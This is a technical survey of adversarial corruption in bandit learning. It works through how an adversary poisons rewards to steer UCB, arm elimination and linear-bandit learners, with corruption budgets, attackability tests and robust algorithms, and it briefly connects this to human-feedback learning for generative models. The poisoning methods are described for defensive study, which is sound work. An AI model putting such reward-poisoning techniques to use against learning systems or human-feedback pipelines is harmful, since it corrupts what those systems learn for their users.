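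*Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Li and colleagues, 2018) simulated an attack on UCB with two actions over ten million rounds. UCB chose the attacker's preferred action 156 times without the attack and in all but two rounds with it. Most of the corruption came near the beginning, when it lowered the other action's average reward, and the total then grew slowly.

Jun and colleagues also attacked ε-greedy, which usually picks the action with the best average but sometimes picks one at random. The total corruption this attack used grew in proportion to the logarithm of the number of rounds. *Near Optimal Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits and Defenses with Smoothed Responses* (2020) presents an attack on UCB that uses close to a proven minimum of corruption, and suggests that UCB may be easier to exploit than algorithms that choose at random, such as ε-greedy.

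If the explore-first learner knew the gap and tried each action 2,763 times, it would have almost the same clean regret as UCB, but an adversary would need a budget of about 276 to mislead it, roughly fifty times the budget needed to mislead UCB. UCB is more fragile because it can abandon an action after a single observation, but it doesn't need to know the gap in advance.

Attacks need little corruption even when rewards must lie between 0 and 1, which rules out very large lies. Active arm elimination tries all remaining actions in turn and permanently drops an action when its average falls clearly below another's. Suppose action 1 averages 0.5 and action 2 averages 0.6, and the algorithm drops an action when the averages differ by more than 2√(ln T / n) after n tries of each. On clean data, it takes 5,526 tries of each action to drop the worse one, for a regret of 553. If the adversary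 turns every reward of action 2 into 0, the difference is 0.5, and the algorithm drops the better action after 221 tries of each. The adversary has then changed rewards by a total of about 133, and the learner loses 0.1 in every remaining round. Lykouris and colleagues point out more generally that corrupting on the order of log T early rounds is enough to make the algorithm drop the best action, after which it can never recover.

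*When Are Linear Stochastic Bandits Attackable?* (Wang, Xu and Wang, 2021) cites Jun and colleagues and Liu and Shroff (2019) as showing that an adversary can take control of any ordinary bandit algorithm with logarithmic total corruption. By the two-world argument, this claim should be limited to algorithms with logarithmic clean regret. The explore-first learner with n = 100,000 is also an ordinary bandit algorithm, but misleading it takes a total corruption of 10,000.

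### Square-root limits in linear bandits

In a linear bandit, each action has known features, and its average reward is a weighted sum of them. The learner has to find the weights. The number of actions may be huge, so researchers usually state regret bounds that don't depend on the gaps. With a fixed number of features, the best such bound on clean data is of order √T, up to logarithmic factors.

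The two-world argument then limits tolerance to order √T. He et al. give an algorithm that nearly reaches this limit without knowing the corruption budget C. Its regret stays near the clean level as long as C is at most √T. They also prove that any algorithm with near-optimal clean regret can suffer linear regret once C exceeds √T.

This is consistent with the smaller limit for optimized algorithms, because algorithms with the same bound across all gaps can differ greatly at a particular gap. If T is 10¹² and the gap is 0.1, a budget of about 1,100 is enough to defeat an optimized algorithm, even though √T is a million. An optimized algorithm quickly drops an action with this gap. One that withstands every corruption up to √T has to keep trying it, so its clean regret must be of order √T even in this easy problem. Comparing speed only at the worst gap would miss this difference.

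The same reasoning explains the C² term in the regret of algorithms that don't know C. Suppose an algorithm guarantees a regret of at most √T + f(C) for every T, ignoring constants and logarithms. A corruption of C = 2√T forces a regret of order T = C²/4, so f(C) must grow at least as fast as C². Bogunovic and colleagues suggest that an algorithm with a higher clean regret might avoid this, but they leave the idea for future work.

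A learner that knows C can tolerate corruption far above √T, but the two-world argument still applies to it. An adversary could hide which world the learner is in until it has tried action 2 about C/(2g) times, so the learner cannot give up on action 2 before then. In world A, these tries lose about C/2 in reward.

More features also help the adversary. Bogunovic and colleagues prove that with d features and d actions, some problems force regret of order Cd on every algorithm, even one that knows C. Suppose one of ten unrelated actions gives a reward of 1 and the others give 0, and the adversary erases the reward whenever the learner picks the good action. With C = 100, the adversary can do this 100 times. Until then all ten actions look the same, so the learner needs about 1,000 rounds to exhaust the adversary's budget and loses nearly all the reward available in those rounds. If the adversary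 had to corrupt every round, the same budget would last only 100 rounds.

### When the false world is impossible

The deception works only if the learner's model allows for the false world. Suppose a learner must stake either 1 or 0.5 on the same gamble each round, and the gamble gains θ on average per unit staked. If θ is positive, the full stake is better. But the half stake also reveals θ, so an adversary cannot hide the truth by falsifying only the rounds with full stakes.

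For a learner that fits θ by least squares, a total corruption of C shifts the estimate after n rounds by at most 4C/n, so the estimate is positive again after 4C/θ rounds. Each of those rounds loses at most θ/2, so the corruption adds at most 2C to the regret, ignoring chance variation. This learner is both very fast and very tolerant of corruption. Its feedback is only nominally bandit feedback, because the reward from either action is equally informative about both.

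Wang, Xu and Wang asked when an adversary with a sublinear budget can make a linear bandit learner choose a target action in nearly every round. In their example, three actions have features (0, 1), (1, 2) and (−1, 2). The true weights are (1, 1), so the actions' mean rewards are 1, 3 and 1. Suppose the target is the first action. The adversary's budget is too small to keep falsifying its rewards, because the learner must choose it in nearly every round. The learner therefore estimates the second weight correctly as 1. The adversary can still make the first weight appear to be some false value w, which makes the other two actions' mean rewards appear to be 2 + w and 2 − w. These add up to 4, so at least one is 2 or more, and the learner chooses that action over the target.

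Without the third action, the attack would succeed, because the false weights (−2, 1) leave the target's reward at 1 and make the second action's reward appear to be 0.

The general test is to solve an optimisation problem for false weights, within the allowed size, that leave the target's reward unchanged and put every other action's reward as far below it as possible. An attack exists exactly when the resulting margin is positive. In that case, the adversary reports rewards based on the false weights whenever the learner tries another action, which any learner with sublinear regret does only a sublinear number of times. If the margin is zero or negative, even LinUCB, the standard version of UCB for linear bandits, which isn't designed to resist corruption, can't be steered to the target with a sublinear budget. In ordinary bandits the actions' rewards are unrelated, so the adversary can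 lower each one separately and an attack always exists.

This kind of safety protects only against an adversary promoting a particular action. In the three-action example, an adversary who only wants to do damage can promote the third action instead. With false weights (−0.2, 0.4), the third action still appears to give a reward of 1, while the first appears to give 0.4 and the second 0.6. The learner settles on the third action and loses 2 in every round. A problem rules out linear regret from a small amount of corruption only if it passes the test for every bad action, as the staking problem does.

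An adversary who doesn't know the true weights has to corrupt the rewards more. Wang, Xu and Wang give an attack with two stages. The adversary first alters the rewards so that the target looks best, which keeps the learner choosing it and lets him observe its true rewards. He then runs the test with his estimates and, if it succeeds, starts the real attack. The total corruption is of order T^(3/4) against LinUCB and T^(4/5) against the robust algorithm of Bogunovic and colleagues, or roughly 32,000 and 63,000 for a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms. A learner that checks for sudden changes in the rewards might notice the switch between the stages.

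Whether an attack is possible can depend on what the adversary knows. In combinatorial bandits, the learner chooses a set of items at once, such as a list of advertisements. *Adversarial Attacks on Combinatorial Multi-Armed Bandits* (2023) counts a problem as attackable only if the corruption needed is sublinear in T and at most polynomial in the number of items. By this standard, the same problem may be attackable by an adversary who knows the reward distributions but not by one who has to learn them.

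Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, extended the test to reinforcement learning, where each action also affects which situation the learner faces next. The result covers problems whose rewards and transitions are linear in known features. If a problem fails the test, steering a standard learner to the target policy takes a budget that grows in proportion to T. They also built linear approximations of more realistic environments and found that the ones classed as attackable were much easier to poison. They point out that the guarantee may not carry over from the approximation to the original environment.

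### Bad luck instead of an adversary

Chance can have the same effect as an adversary. If the best action happens to give poor rewards in its first few tries, a fast learner stops choosing it and so gets almost no new evidence in its favour. Fan and Glynn worked out how often this happens to optimized algorithms.

Regret is usually close to its average. For two actions, a gap of 0.1 and a million rounds, it is approximately normal with a mean of 276 and a standard deviation of 105. If the normal curve also held far from the mean, a regret above 10,000 would practically never occur. But for normal rewards and many other continuous distributions, Fan and Glynn prove that the probability of a regret above x falls only like 1/x, for x between any fixed power of T and some fraction of T. This puts the chance of a regret above 10,000 at very roughly one in 10,000. (The theorem determines the exponent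 but not the constant.)

The formula for larger lies also explains this tail. For UCB to abandon the best action because it seems worse by h, its first 2 ln T / h² rewards have to average g + h too low. For normal rewards with a variance of 1, the probability of this is about

T^(−(1 + g/h)²).

For g = 0.1, it is T⁻⁴ at h = 0.1 and T^(−1.21) at h = 1, and it approaches 1/T for larger h. The most likely accident is a few extremely bad rewards at the start, as in the attack that needs the least corruption. For the learner to overrate the worse action for most of the run, it would need a number of lucky rewards proportional to T, which is exponentially unlikely. Fan and Glynn confirm that when regret is large, the average rewards of the worse actions still look normal.

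Someone designing an algorithm for low average regret has little reason to prevent such accidents, because a loss of 100,000 with a probability of one in a million adds only 0.1 to the average. Such a loss matters much more to anyone who wants to avoid large losses, since the average squared regret grows roughly like T or faster.

Yes-or-no rewards limit how bad the first few rewards can be, so the tail of the regret distribution is somewhat thinner. With success rates of 60% and 50%, the probability that regret exceeds x falls like x^(−1.32). The exponent approaches −1 as the two rates get closer.

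These results assume that the algorithm models the rewards correctly. Small errors in the model can make large regret much more common. The table shows Fan and Glynn's results for KL-UCB, an optimized version of UCB, with two actions and normally distributed rewards.

| Actual rewards | Probability of regret above x | Growth of average regret |
|---|---|---|
| As the algorithm assumes | about x^(−1) | ln T |
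| Variance twice as large as assumed | about x^(−0.5) | at least about T^0.5 |
| Variance four times as large | about x^(−0.25) | at least about T^0.75 |
| Right variance, but each reward keeps half of the previous deviation | at least about x^(−0.33) | at least about T^0.67 |

In the last row, the algorithm has the right distribution for each single reward, and its only error is to treat rewards as independent. Bad rewards actually come in runs, and a run at the start makes a good action look much worse than it is. The same thing happens with yes-or-no rewards. Suppose the best action succeeds 80% of the time and the next best 70%. With independent rewards, the exponent of the tail is −1.34. If the best action instead succeeds with probability 0.875 after a success and 0.5 after a failure, its overall rate is still 80%, but the exponent becomes −0.58, and average regret grows at least about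 as fast as T^0.42.

More exploration makes the tail of the regret distribution thinner. Fan and Glynn multiply the amount of exploration by 1 + b, which for normal rewards means replacing 2 ln T in the index with 2(1 + b) ln T. Average regret on clean data rises by the same factor, and the probability of a regret above x falls at least as fast as x^(−(1+b)). They also prove that for normal rewards, no algorithm with lower average regret can guarantee a tail this thin at every gap. The modified algorithm keeps logarithmic regret even if the variance is up to 1 + b times as large as assumed, and it tolerates limited correlation between rewards.

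For b = 1 and a gap of 0.1, the average regret over a million rounds rises from 276 to about 553, but the chance of regret above 10,000 falls from roughly one in 10,000 to one in 100 million. The same change gives much less protection against an adversary, who can still mislead UCB with a single false reward if it is too low by about 7.5 instead of 5.4.

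## Bandit algorithms that learn fast and tolerate corruption

The attacks on UCB and arm elimination need little corruption because the adversary alters a reward only when the learner tries the action he wants to hide. He can't do this if he has to commit to his changes before the learner acts and the learner chooses at random. To make an action that is better by 0.1 look worse by 0.1, he then has to commit to lowering its reward by 0.2 in every round, so a corruption budget of 1,000 lasts only 5,000 rounds.

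A deterministic learner such as UCB lacks this protection. The adversary can predict the learner's choices and falsify rewards only in the rounds when the learner will try the better action, so the attack needs no more corruption than if the adversary saw each choice. Lykouris and colleagues point out that refined versions such as KL-UCB have the same weakness.

Besides choosing at random, the learner must keep trying actions that look bad. If it chose at random for 5,000 rounds and then settled on one action for good, a corruption budget of 1,000 could still be enough to make it choose the wrong one.

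### A race between fast and slow layers

Lykouris and colleagues started from active arm elimination. Their first design assumes the learner knows the corruption budget C. It runs two copies of the algorithm, one fast and one slow. In each round, the learner uses the slow copy with probability 1/C and the fast copy otherwise, and each copy learns only from the rounds in which it is used.

The adversary doesn't know which copy will act, so each false reward reaches the slow copy with probability at most 1/C. The total corruption that reaches it therefore averages at most 1, however large C is. After n tries of an action, the slow copy uses a margin of about

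√(log T / n) + log T / n,

where the second term absorbs the corruption it is likely to see. Because its decisions are reliable, any action it drops is also removed from the fast copy. If the fast copy has no actions left, the learner plays one that the slow copy still allows.

Suppose two actions have average rewards of 0.5 and 0.6, and the run lasts a billion rounds. A budget of 200 is enough to make ordinary arm elimination drop the better action, after which it loses 100 million. With C = 200, the slow copy acts once in 200 rounds and needs about 16,600 rounds of its own to drop the worse action. That takes about 3.3 million rounds in total, so the learner loses at most about 330,000. If nobody corrupts the rewards, running two copies roughly doubles the regret, from 829 to 1,658. (These figures ignore chance variation and the small second term in the margin.)

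When the learner doesn't know C, it runs about log₂ T copies of the algorithm, called layers, and uses layer ℓ with probability 2^(−ℓ). Higher layers learn more slowly but are exposed to less corruption. When a layer drops an action, all faster layers drop it too. The faster layers therefore provide an early guess at the best action, which the slower layers later confirm or correct.

The example has 30 layers. Layer 8 is the first that receives less than one unit of corruption on average, since it is used once in 256 rounds. It finishes after about 4.2 million rounds, which limits the loss to about 424,000. The learner also has to run the other layers, and most of them must identify the worse action separately, which raises the clean regret to about 14,000.

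Lykouris and colleagues prove that, with high probability, regret is at most of order

(KC log T + log T) log T / Δ,

summed over the worse actions, each with its own gap Δ. The clean part is log² T / Δ, compared with log T / Δ for the two-copy design, so not knowing the budget adds a factor of log T.

The corruption term is a more serious limitation because it multiplies C by log² T and divides by the gap. For the same two actions over a million rounds, a corruption budget of 133 defeats ordinary arm elimination. Layer 8 would need about 2.8 million rounds to finish, so the guarantee is useless in this case, although faster layers may still identify the better action.

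### Adding the cost of corruption

Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019), in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, replaced the layers with an algorithm called BARBAR, which never permanently drops an action. It divides the run into epochs, each at least about four times as long as the first part of the formula for the previous one requires, and works as follows:

1. Estimate each action's gap from the rewards in the previous epoch only.
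2. Plan a number of tries for each action proportional to 1/(estimated gap)², so that actions that look bad get fewer tries but always some.
3. Spread these tries over the epoch by choosing actions at random in the planned proportions.

Because the learner tries actions at random times, the adversary can't predict which rounds to corrupt to affect a rarely tried action. Suppose an epoch has 100,000 rounds, the learner tries one action in 1% of them, and the adversary lowers that action's rewards by a total of 1,000 units across the epoch. Only about 10 of those units fall on the 1,000 rounds in which the learner tries the action, which lowers its average observed reward by about 0.01.

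A false estimate changes how often BARBAR tries each action in the next epoch, which affects later estimates. In the proof, this influence shrinks by a factor of eight with each epoch, while the possible number of tries grows only by a factor of four. The extra regret therefore halves each epoch, and its total stays proportional to the original corruption.

The resulting bound on expected regret is of order

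KC + log²(KT) / Δ,

with the second term again summed over the worse actions. Corruption now adds to the clean regret without a factor of 1/Δ or log² T. However, the published algorithm multiplies its planned tries by a constant above 1,000, so the bound shows how regret grows but doesn't establish that BARBAR beats the race in a short run.

BARBAR's regret can actually grow by the factor K. Suppose one of ten actions gives a reward of 1 and the others give 0, and the adversary makes the good action appear to give 0 for an entire epoch of about C rounds. All ten actions then look equally good, so BARBAR tries each of them on the order of C times in the next epoch, which adds about 9C to its regret. Gupta and colleagues could remove the factor K if the learner knows the budget, the smallest gap or the best average reward. *Efficient and Optimal Policy Gradient Algorithm for Corrupted Multi-armed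 Bandits* (Liu, Wang and Fang, 2025) lists two later algorithms that remove it without such knowledge, but both still have a clean regret of order log² T.

### One algorithm for random and adversarial rewards

A different approach starts from algorithms that assume nothing about how rewards are generated. The best known, Exp3, adapts Hedge to bandit feedback. Its regret is at most √(KT), up to logarithmic factors, even if an adversary chooses every reward, but this guarantee is no better when the rewards are random.

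These algorithms estimate the loss of every action in every round. The estimate for the chosen action is its observed loss divided by p, the probability of choosing it, and the estimate for every other action is zero. On average, each estimate equals the loss the learner would have seen under full feedback. If an adversary adds a false loss c to an action before seeing the learner's choice, the action's estimate therefore changes by p × c/p = c on average, however small p is. An adversary who sees the choice first can limit its corruption to rounds when the learner chooses that action. If p is 1%, each unit of corruption then changes the action's total estimated loss by 100.

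Tsallis-INF, developed by Julian Zimmert and Yevgeny Seldin, uses such estimates but explores more than Hedge does. With two actions, if one is behind by D in estimated total loss after t rounds, the learner tries it with a probability of about

1/(1 + D/√t)².

For a gap of Δ, D is about Δt, so this probability is roughly 1/(Δ²t). At Δ = 0.1, it is 0.8% after 10,000 rounds and 0.01% after a million. Adding up these probabilities over T rounds gives about log T / Δ² tries of the worse action and a regret of order log T / Δ. The learner can therefore keep trying the worse action at unpredictable times and still have logarithmic regret.

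*Adversarially Robust Multi-Armed Bandit Algorithm with Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds* (Ito, Tsuchiya and Honda, 2022) reports that Tsallis-INF achieves regret of order log T / Δ, summed over the worse actions, with random rewards and √(KT) with adversarial ones. It does so without advance information about which kind of rewards it will receive. If R is the bound for random rewards, the paper gives a regret of order R + √(CR) when those rewards are corrupted within a budget C.

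Such a bound has a short proof when there are only two actions. Let P be the expected number of times the learner tries the worse action, and let G be its expected regret on the rewards it receives.

1. For any rewards, random or not, the algorithm guarantees G ≤ a√(P log T) for some constant a. (This leaves out a smaller term.) Since P is at most T, it already limits regret to order √(T log T) against an adversary.
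2. With uncorrupted random rewards, G = ΔP. Corruption can change the difference between the two actions' totals by at most 2C, so G ≥ ΔP − 2C, or P ≤ (G + 2C)/Δ.
3. Together, these give G² ≤ A(G + 2C), where A = a² log T / Δ.
4. Solving for G gives G ≤ A + √(2AC).

The same guarantee covers all three cases, and only step 2 depends on the corruption. Ito and colleagues use this argument for their algorithm, which also takes advantage of rewards that vary little. If the variance is 0.05 instead of the maximum of 0.25, the main term in its clean regret falls to about a fifth. This also reduces the extra regret the bound allows for corruption.

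Robustness still comes with higher regret on clean data. According to Ito and colleagues, the leading term of Tsallis-INF's regret is about twice the best possible for random rewards, and their own algorithm's is close to twice the optimum for given variances. They ask whether an algorithm can close this gap without losing robustness.

Tsallis-INF keeps sublinear regret against an adversary who commits first, as long as the corruption budget grows more slowly than T. No algorithm can tolerate a faster-growing budget when regret is measured on the true rewards. Exp3 tolerates the same amount of corruption but has a much weaker guarantee on clean data. So for this adversary and expected regret, a faster algorithm isn't necessarily less tolerant of corruption, which contradicts reading (c).

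### What logarithmic regret still rules out

Lykouris and colleagues nevertheless prove in their Theorem 4 that, for some problems, any algorithm whose regret without corruption is of order log T / Δ must suffer regret proportional to the corruption when feedback is corrupted. This result holds even when the adversary commits to its corruptions first and the learner knows the corruption budget.

A fast learner tries an action it considers worse at most on the order of log T / Δ² times. The proof uses this limit by dividing most of the run into about log T periods, each twice as long as all the time before it. In at least one of them, the learner tries the worse-looking action only a constant number of times on average. The adversary falsifies the rewards until that period starts and then stops.

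Suppose the period starts after 10,000 rounds and lasts 20,000. Action 1 is better by 0.1, but for those first 10,000 rounds the adversary makes it look worse by 0.1, which takes a total corruption of about 2,000. So the learner settles on action 2. With some fixed probability, its few tries of action 1 during the period don't reveal the change.

Lykouris and colleagues measure regret on the altered rewards. On those rewards, the learner earns 1,000 more than action 1 in the first part and 2,000 less in the second, so its regret is 1,000, or half the corruption. This ratio stays the same for longer runs.

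This does not contradict the bound of order R + √(CR), which also counts the altered rewards, because Theorem 4 is about single runs, while the bound is on the average over runs. If the learner notices the change soon after round 10,000, it keeps its early gain and finishes with a regret of −1,000. If half of all runs end this way and the other half end with a regret of 1,000, the average is zero. Theorem 4 therefore also applies to Tsallis-INF, which can have low expected regret and still have large losses in individual runs.

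These two kinds of run have regrets of 3,000 and 1,000 on the true rewards, so the regrets no longer cancel out. Ito and colleagues explain that switching from altered to true rewards adds at most order C to their bound, which becomes R + C.

| Result | Rewards counted | Kind of regret | Effect of corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lykouris and colleagues, Theorem 4 | Altered | Single run, with constant probability | At least of order C |
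| Ito and colleagues, upper bound | Altered | Average over runs | At most of order √(CR) |
| Ito and colleagues, converted | True | Average over runs | At most of order C |
| Gupta and colleagues, upper bound | True | Average over runs | At most of order KC |
| Gupta and colleagues, lower bound | True | Average over runs | At least of order C |

The lower bound in the last row applies to every algorithm, fast or slow, and works like the one for expert advice. If one action always gives a reward of 1 and the other 0, the adversary can hide which is better by swapping their rewards in a random half of the rounds, and the learner loses half the true reward. Exp3 still has low regret on the altered rewards, because both actions then give about the same total reward. Gupta and colleagues explain that its losses in the uncorrupted rounds balance its gains in the corrupted ones.

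Slower learning can therefore help only if the altered rewards are the ones that matter. With a corruption budget of 100,000 over a million rounds, Exp3 guarantees losses of order 1,000 at most on the altered rewards, while Theorem 4 allows losses of order 100,000 in some runs of a faster algorithm. With fake reviews or click fraud, the true rewards matter, so slower learning gives no such advantage.

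Theorem 4 also gives little information about how common these losses are. For a gap of 1/6, the largest the proof allows, its lower bound on their probability is less than one in a trillion, although the actual probability may be much higher. A related theorem covers the average of the positive regrets alone and applies to algorithms whose clean regret grows more slowly than log² T / Δ. Gupta and colleagues point out that a slightly slower algorithm might not be subject to that theorem's bound.

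### Removing the last logarithmic factor

Liu, Wang and Fang wanted clean regret of order log T with less computation than algorithms like Tsallis-INF, which solve an optimisation problem in every round. They analyzed SAMBA, an existing algorithm that keeps a probability for each action and updates it with a few additions and multiplications. The action with the highest probability is the leader. If the learner tries another action and receives reward r, that action's probability p rises by αpr, where α is the learning rate. If it tries the leader, each other action's probability p falls by αp²r divided by the leader's probability.

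Once the best action leads, the probability p of a worse action falls by αΔp² per round on average. So 1/p grows by about αΔ per round, and p is roughly 1/(αΔt). With two actions, the regret without corruption is about ln T / α, so a larger α makes the algorithm faster.

Corruption of size c in one round reduces that round's growth in 1/p by at most 2αc. To recover from a total corruption of C, the learner therefore needs about 2C/Δ extra rounds, whatever the value of α. It loses at most Δ in each extra round, or about 2C in total. In this approximation, which ignores chance variation, a higher learning rate speeds up learning without increasing the loss from corruption, which contradicts reading (a) for this setting.

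There is an upper limit on α, however. If the best action has an average reward of r*, the proof requires

α < Δ/(r* − Δ).

Above that limit, we can no longer argue that a good action recovers from a low probability. For r* = 0.9 and Δ = 0.1, the limit is 0.125. Choosing α safely requires some prior knowledge of the gap, but not of C.

For K actions, Liu and colleagues prove a bound of order

K log T / Δ + C/Δ

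on the true rewards. This removes a factor of log T from BARBAR's clean regret. They call the result optimal, but that is only true if one treats the gap as a constant. On the same count, Tsallis-INF has a corruption term of C, without the factor 1/Δ, so SAMBA's advantage is mainly computational.

In simulations with nine actions over 100,000 rounds, SAMBA took 2.3 seconds per run, while an implementation of an optimisation-based method took about 29 minutes. SAMBA had the lowest regret in most settings, but its advantage shrank as corruption grew. In another test, the adversary began using its corruption budget of 3,000 a quarter of the way through the run. With six actions, SAMBA's average regret was 630, while the other four algorithms had between 1,474 and 4,189. With 30 actions, SAMBA's was 3,534 and the others had between 10,189 and 14,644. The simulations used four fixed patterns of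 corruption, none designed to exploit SAMBA in particular, so they don't test its worst case.

### When a constant share of rewards is false

All these defences rely on a limited corruption budget. Agrawal and colleagues consider a setting where an arbitrary value replaces each observation with probability ε. The race between layers no longer helps there, because a layer that acts once in 256 rounds still has the same fraction of its rewards corrupted as any other layer.

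CRIMED replaces the average of each action's rewards with the median. It assumes that uncorrupted rewards are normally distributed with a known variance, so their median equals their mean. The false values can follow any distribution and change over time, but the adversary can't choose which rounds to corrupt.

No learner can tell two actions apart if the gap between them is below a minimum, which is 0.28 standard deviations for ε = 10%. False values can shift each median by up to half of this minimum, even with unlimited data, so CRIMED adds the full minimum back to the difference between the medians when it assesses an action that looks worse.

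Above the minimum gap, regret on the true rewards remains logarithmic, even though the number of false observations grows in proportion to T. Learning is much slower when the gap is close to the minimum. The table uses the formulas of Agrawal and colleagues to show the leading term for the number of times a good algorithm must try the worse action in a million rounds with variance 1.

| Gap | Tries, no corruption | Tries, ε = 10% |
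|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | 98 |
| 0.5 | 111 | about 1,050 |
| 0.28 or less | 352 or more | no logarithmic guarantee possible |

CRIMED matches this leading term as T grows, for any ε below 50%. The remaining terms in its guarantee are of order (log T)^0.99, which is hardly smaller than log T for any realistic run. The algorithm starts by trying every action a minimum number of times. Agrawal and colleagues think this step is necessary only for their proof, and a version that tries each action just once at the start had lower regret in their experiments.

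The learner has to know an upper limit on ε. Agrawal and colleagues prove that without one, it can't construct a valid confidence interval for an action's true mean, so it can't reliably tell how much of an observed difference false rewards could explain.

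## Human comparisons and games: slowing the learning rate to gain tolerance

Most of the bandit learners above choose from a list of separate actions, and each time they try a worse action they lose the full gap between its reward and the best action's. A learner that sets a price or a dose can test small changes around its current choice. Near the best action, these tests lose very little reward, yet an adversary who wants to stay hidden has to falsify every one of them. Two 2025 papers with three authors in common study such learners, one for human comparisons and one for games. Both conclude that lowering the learning rate makes the learner more tolerant of corrupted feedback but slower.

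### Learning from comparisons

People often find it easier to say which of two options they prefer than to put a number on either. Cheng, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Imperfect Human Feedback*, studied learners that rely on such answers, as recommendation systems and the developers of generative models do. In each round the learner offers a user two actions, a and a′. The user picks a with probability

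σ(µ(a) − µ(a′)),

where µ is the user's utility, which the learner never sees, and σ is an increasing function such as the logistic curve. If the utilities are equal, the user picks each action half of the time. With the logistic curve, an advantage of 1 raises the probability to 73%.

Corruption adds an amount c to the difference in utility, and the budget C limits the total size of these amounts. The adversary sees both actions before choosing c. A small c only makes one answer slightly more likely than it should be, so the adversary cannot simply reverse an answer.

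Cheng and colleagues assume that the utility is strongly concave, meaning it curves downward everywhere at least as sharply as some fixed parabola. There is then a single best action, and an action at distance s from it has lower utility by at least a constant times s². If the best action lies inside the allowed range and the utility is smooth, the difference is also at most a constant times s².

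### How much corruption the clean regret allows

Lemma E.1 in the paper's appendix is a ceiling of type (b). If an algorithm's clean regret is at most of order T^a, a corruption budget of order T^((1+a)/2) can cause linear regret. The lemma is about a learner that receives a numerical reward for one action per round.

A one-dimensional version of the proof applies the two-world argument to a coffee machine that adds s spoons of sugar, with s between 0 and 1, and gets a noisy rating for each cup. In world A the drinker's utility is −s², so no sugar is best. In world B it is s − s², so half a spoon is best. Nobody corrupts the ratings in world A, but in world B an adversary lowers each rating by s, so the machine behaves the same way in both.

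1. In world A, a cup with s spoons loses s². If the clean regret is R, the squares of all the sugar amounts add up to R.
2. In world B, the adversary pays s for each cup. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, T amounts whose squares add up to R have a sum of at most √(RT), so this budget is enough.
3. A cup with s spoons loses 1/4 − s + s² in world B. The total regret is therefore at least T/4 − √(RT), which is linear whenever R is sublinear.

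Setting R = T^a in step 2 gives the lemma. Over a million rounds with a clean regret of 1,000, the adversary needs at most about 31,600, and the machine loses at least 218,000 in world B.

With two separate actions, the same clean regret would let an adversary succeed with a budget of 2,000. The coffee machine is harder to mislead because it can experiment at little loss. If it puts 0.03 spoons of sugar in every cup, it loses about 0.001 per cup in world A, while the adversary in world B has to use up 0.03 of its budget per cup.

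Comparisons change this calculation only slightly. The adversary has to falsify the difference between two utilities, which never requires more corruption than falsifying both separately. For σ(x) = (1 + x)/2, the budget at most doubles, to 2√(RT).

### How the learning rate buys tolerance

RoSMID, the main algorithm of Cheng and colleagues, adapts a method Wataru Kumagai published in 2017 for comparisons without corruption. In each round, it offers the user its current action and a second one a short distance away in a random direction. It moves the current action in the direction indicated by the user's answer, by an amount that depends on the learning rate η.

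Their Proposition 2 covers an adversary whose budget the learner doesn't know. If η is of order T^(−a), with a between 0.5 and 1, RoSMID's regret stays sublinear for any budget that grows more slowly than T^((1+a)/2). On clean data its regret is of order T^a, up to logarithmic factors, and for some utilities it can't be lower. The table gives these orders for a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms.

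| Setting a | Clean regret, T^a | Tolerance, T^((1+a)/2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 31,600 |
| 0.8 | 63,100 | 251,000 |
| 0.9 | 251,000 | 501,000 |

The second row has 63 times the clean regret of the first but only 8 times the tolerance, because tolerance grows with the square root of the regret.

Reading (a) is correct for RoSMID. Proposition 2 guarantees that each setting withstands corruption budgets up to its limit, and the lemma, carried over to comparisons, gives an attack that succeeds at about that limit. The same attack works against every algorithm with the same clean regret, so none of them can have a better exponent on strongly concave problems. Cheng and colleagues leave the best possible trade-off open, but these two results determine how much corruption it takes to cause linear regret, up to constants and logarithms, though not how much regret a smaller amount of corruption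 must add.

The paper calls this the first formal analysis of such a trade-off in online learning. Bogunovic and colleagues had already proved a similar limit for linear bandits, so the paper's main new result is that adjusting a single setting moves an algorithm along that limit.

Raising the learning rate η speeds up convergence only up to a point. The regret bound also contains a term proportional to ηT, which reflects the randomness in users' answers. Once η exceeds about 1/√T, this term dominates, and raising η further worsens both the guarantee for uncorrupted feedback and the tolerance to corruption.

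### Wider tests or smaller steps

A lower learning rate η makes RoSMID's steps smaller but moves the two options in each comparison further apart. After t rounds, the distance between them is roughly 1/√(ηt). After a million rounds, it is about 0.03 for a = 0.5 and 0.25 for a = 0.8.

This distance, r, explains both columns of the table. Near the best action, offering a second option at distance r loses about r² per round, or Tr² in total. With r = 1/√(ηT), the total is 1/η, which is T^a. An adversary might instead try to hold the learner at a wrong action, where the utility still rises towards the right one. The two options then differ in utility by about r, and the adversary has to cancel this difference in every round, which takes about Tr = T^((1+a)/2) in total.

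A slow learner that made only tiny tests would not get this protection. Dueling bandit gradient descent, an older algorithm by Yisong Yue and Thorsten Joachims, separates the effects of step size and test distance. When a user prefers the second option, the algorithm moves its action by a fixed distance of order 1/√T. Changing the test distance does not change the size of this step, because the nominal learning rate is proportional to the test distance and the gradient estimate is inversely proportional to it.

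Cheng and colleagues prove in Proposition 3 that this algorithm still trades speed for tolerance. With tests at a distance of order T^(−b), for b up to 0.25, its clean regret and its guaranteed tolerance are both of order T^(1−b). Over a million rounds, both are about 31,600 at b = 0.25 and about 501,000 at b = 0.05, and the increase comes entirely from the wider tests.

Clean regret and tolerance have the same exponent here, as they do with two separate actions. The algorithm accepts any concave utility, including a linear one, for which a test at distance r can lose an amount proportional to r. The learner then has no low-regret tests, and the adversary needs no more corruption than the learner incurs in regret.

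On these guarantees, RoSMID at a = 0.5 has much lower clean regret than dueling bandit gradient descent at b = 0.25, and both tolerate budgets up to order T^0.75. This is not a fair counterexample to reading (c), because the older algorithm solves a more general problem and may do better than its guarantee when the utility is strongly concave.

### When people's answers improve over time

Corruption is less harmful if it fades and the learner knows how fast. Cheng and colleagues had in mind people who gradually discover their own preferences, as behavioural studies suggest people do. They assume that the error in round t is at most of order t^(ρ−1), so the total over T rounds is at most of order T^ρ. For ρ = 0.5, an error could be as large as 1 in the first round, 0.1 in round 100 and 0.01 in round 10,000.

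If the learner knows ρ, RoSMID's regret is at most of order √T or T^ρ, whichever is larger, up to logarithmic factors. If total corruption is at most of order √T, the learner can therefore keep the learning rate it would use on clean data, and its regret stays of order √T. Over a million rounds, that limit is a total corruption of about 1,000.

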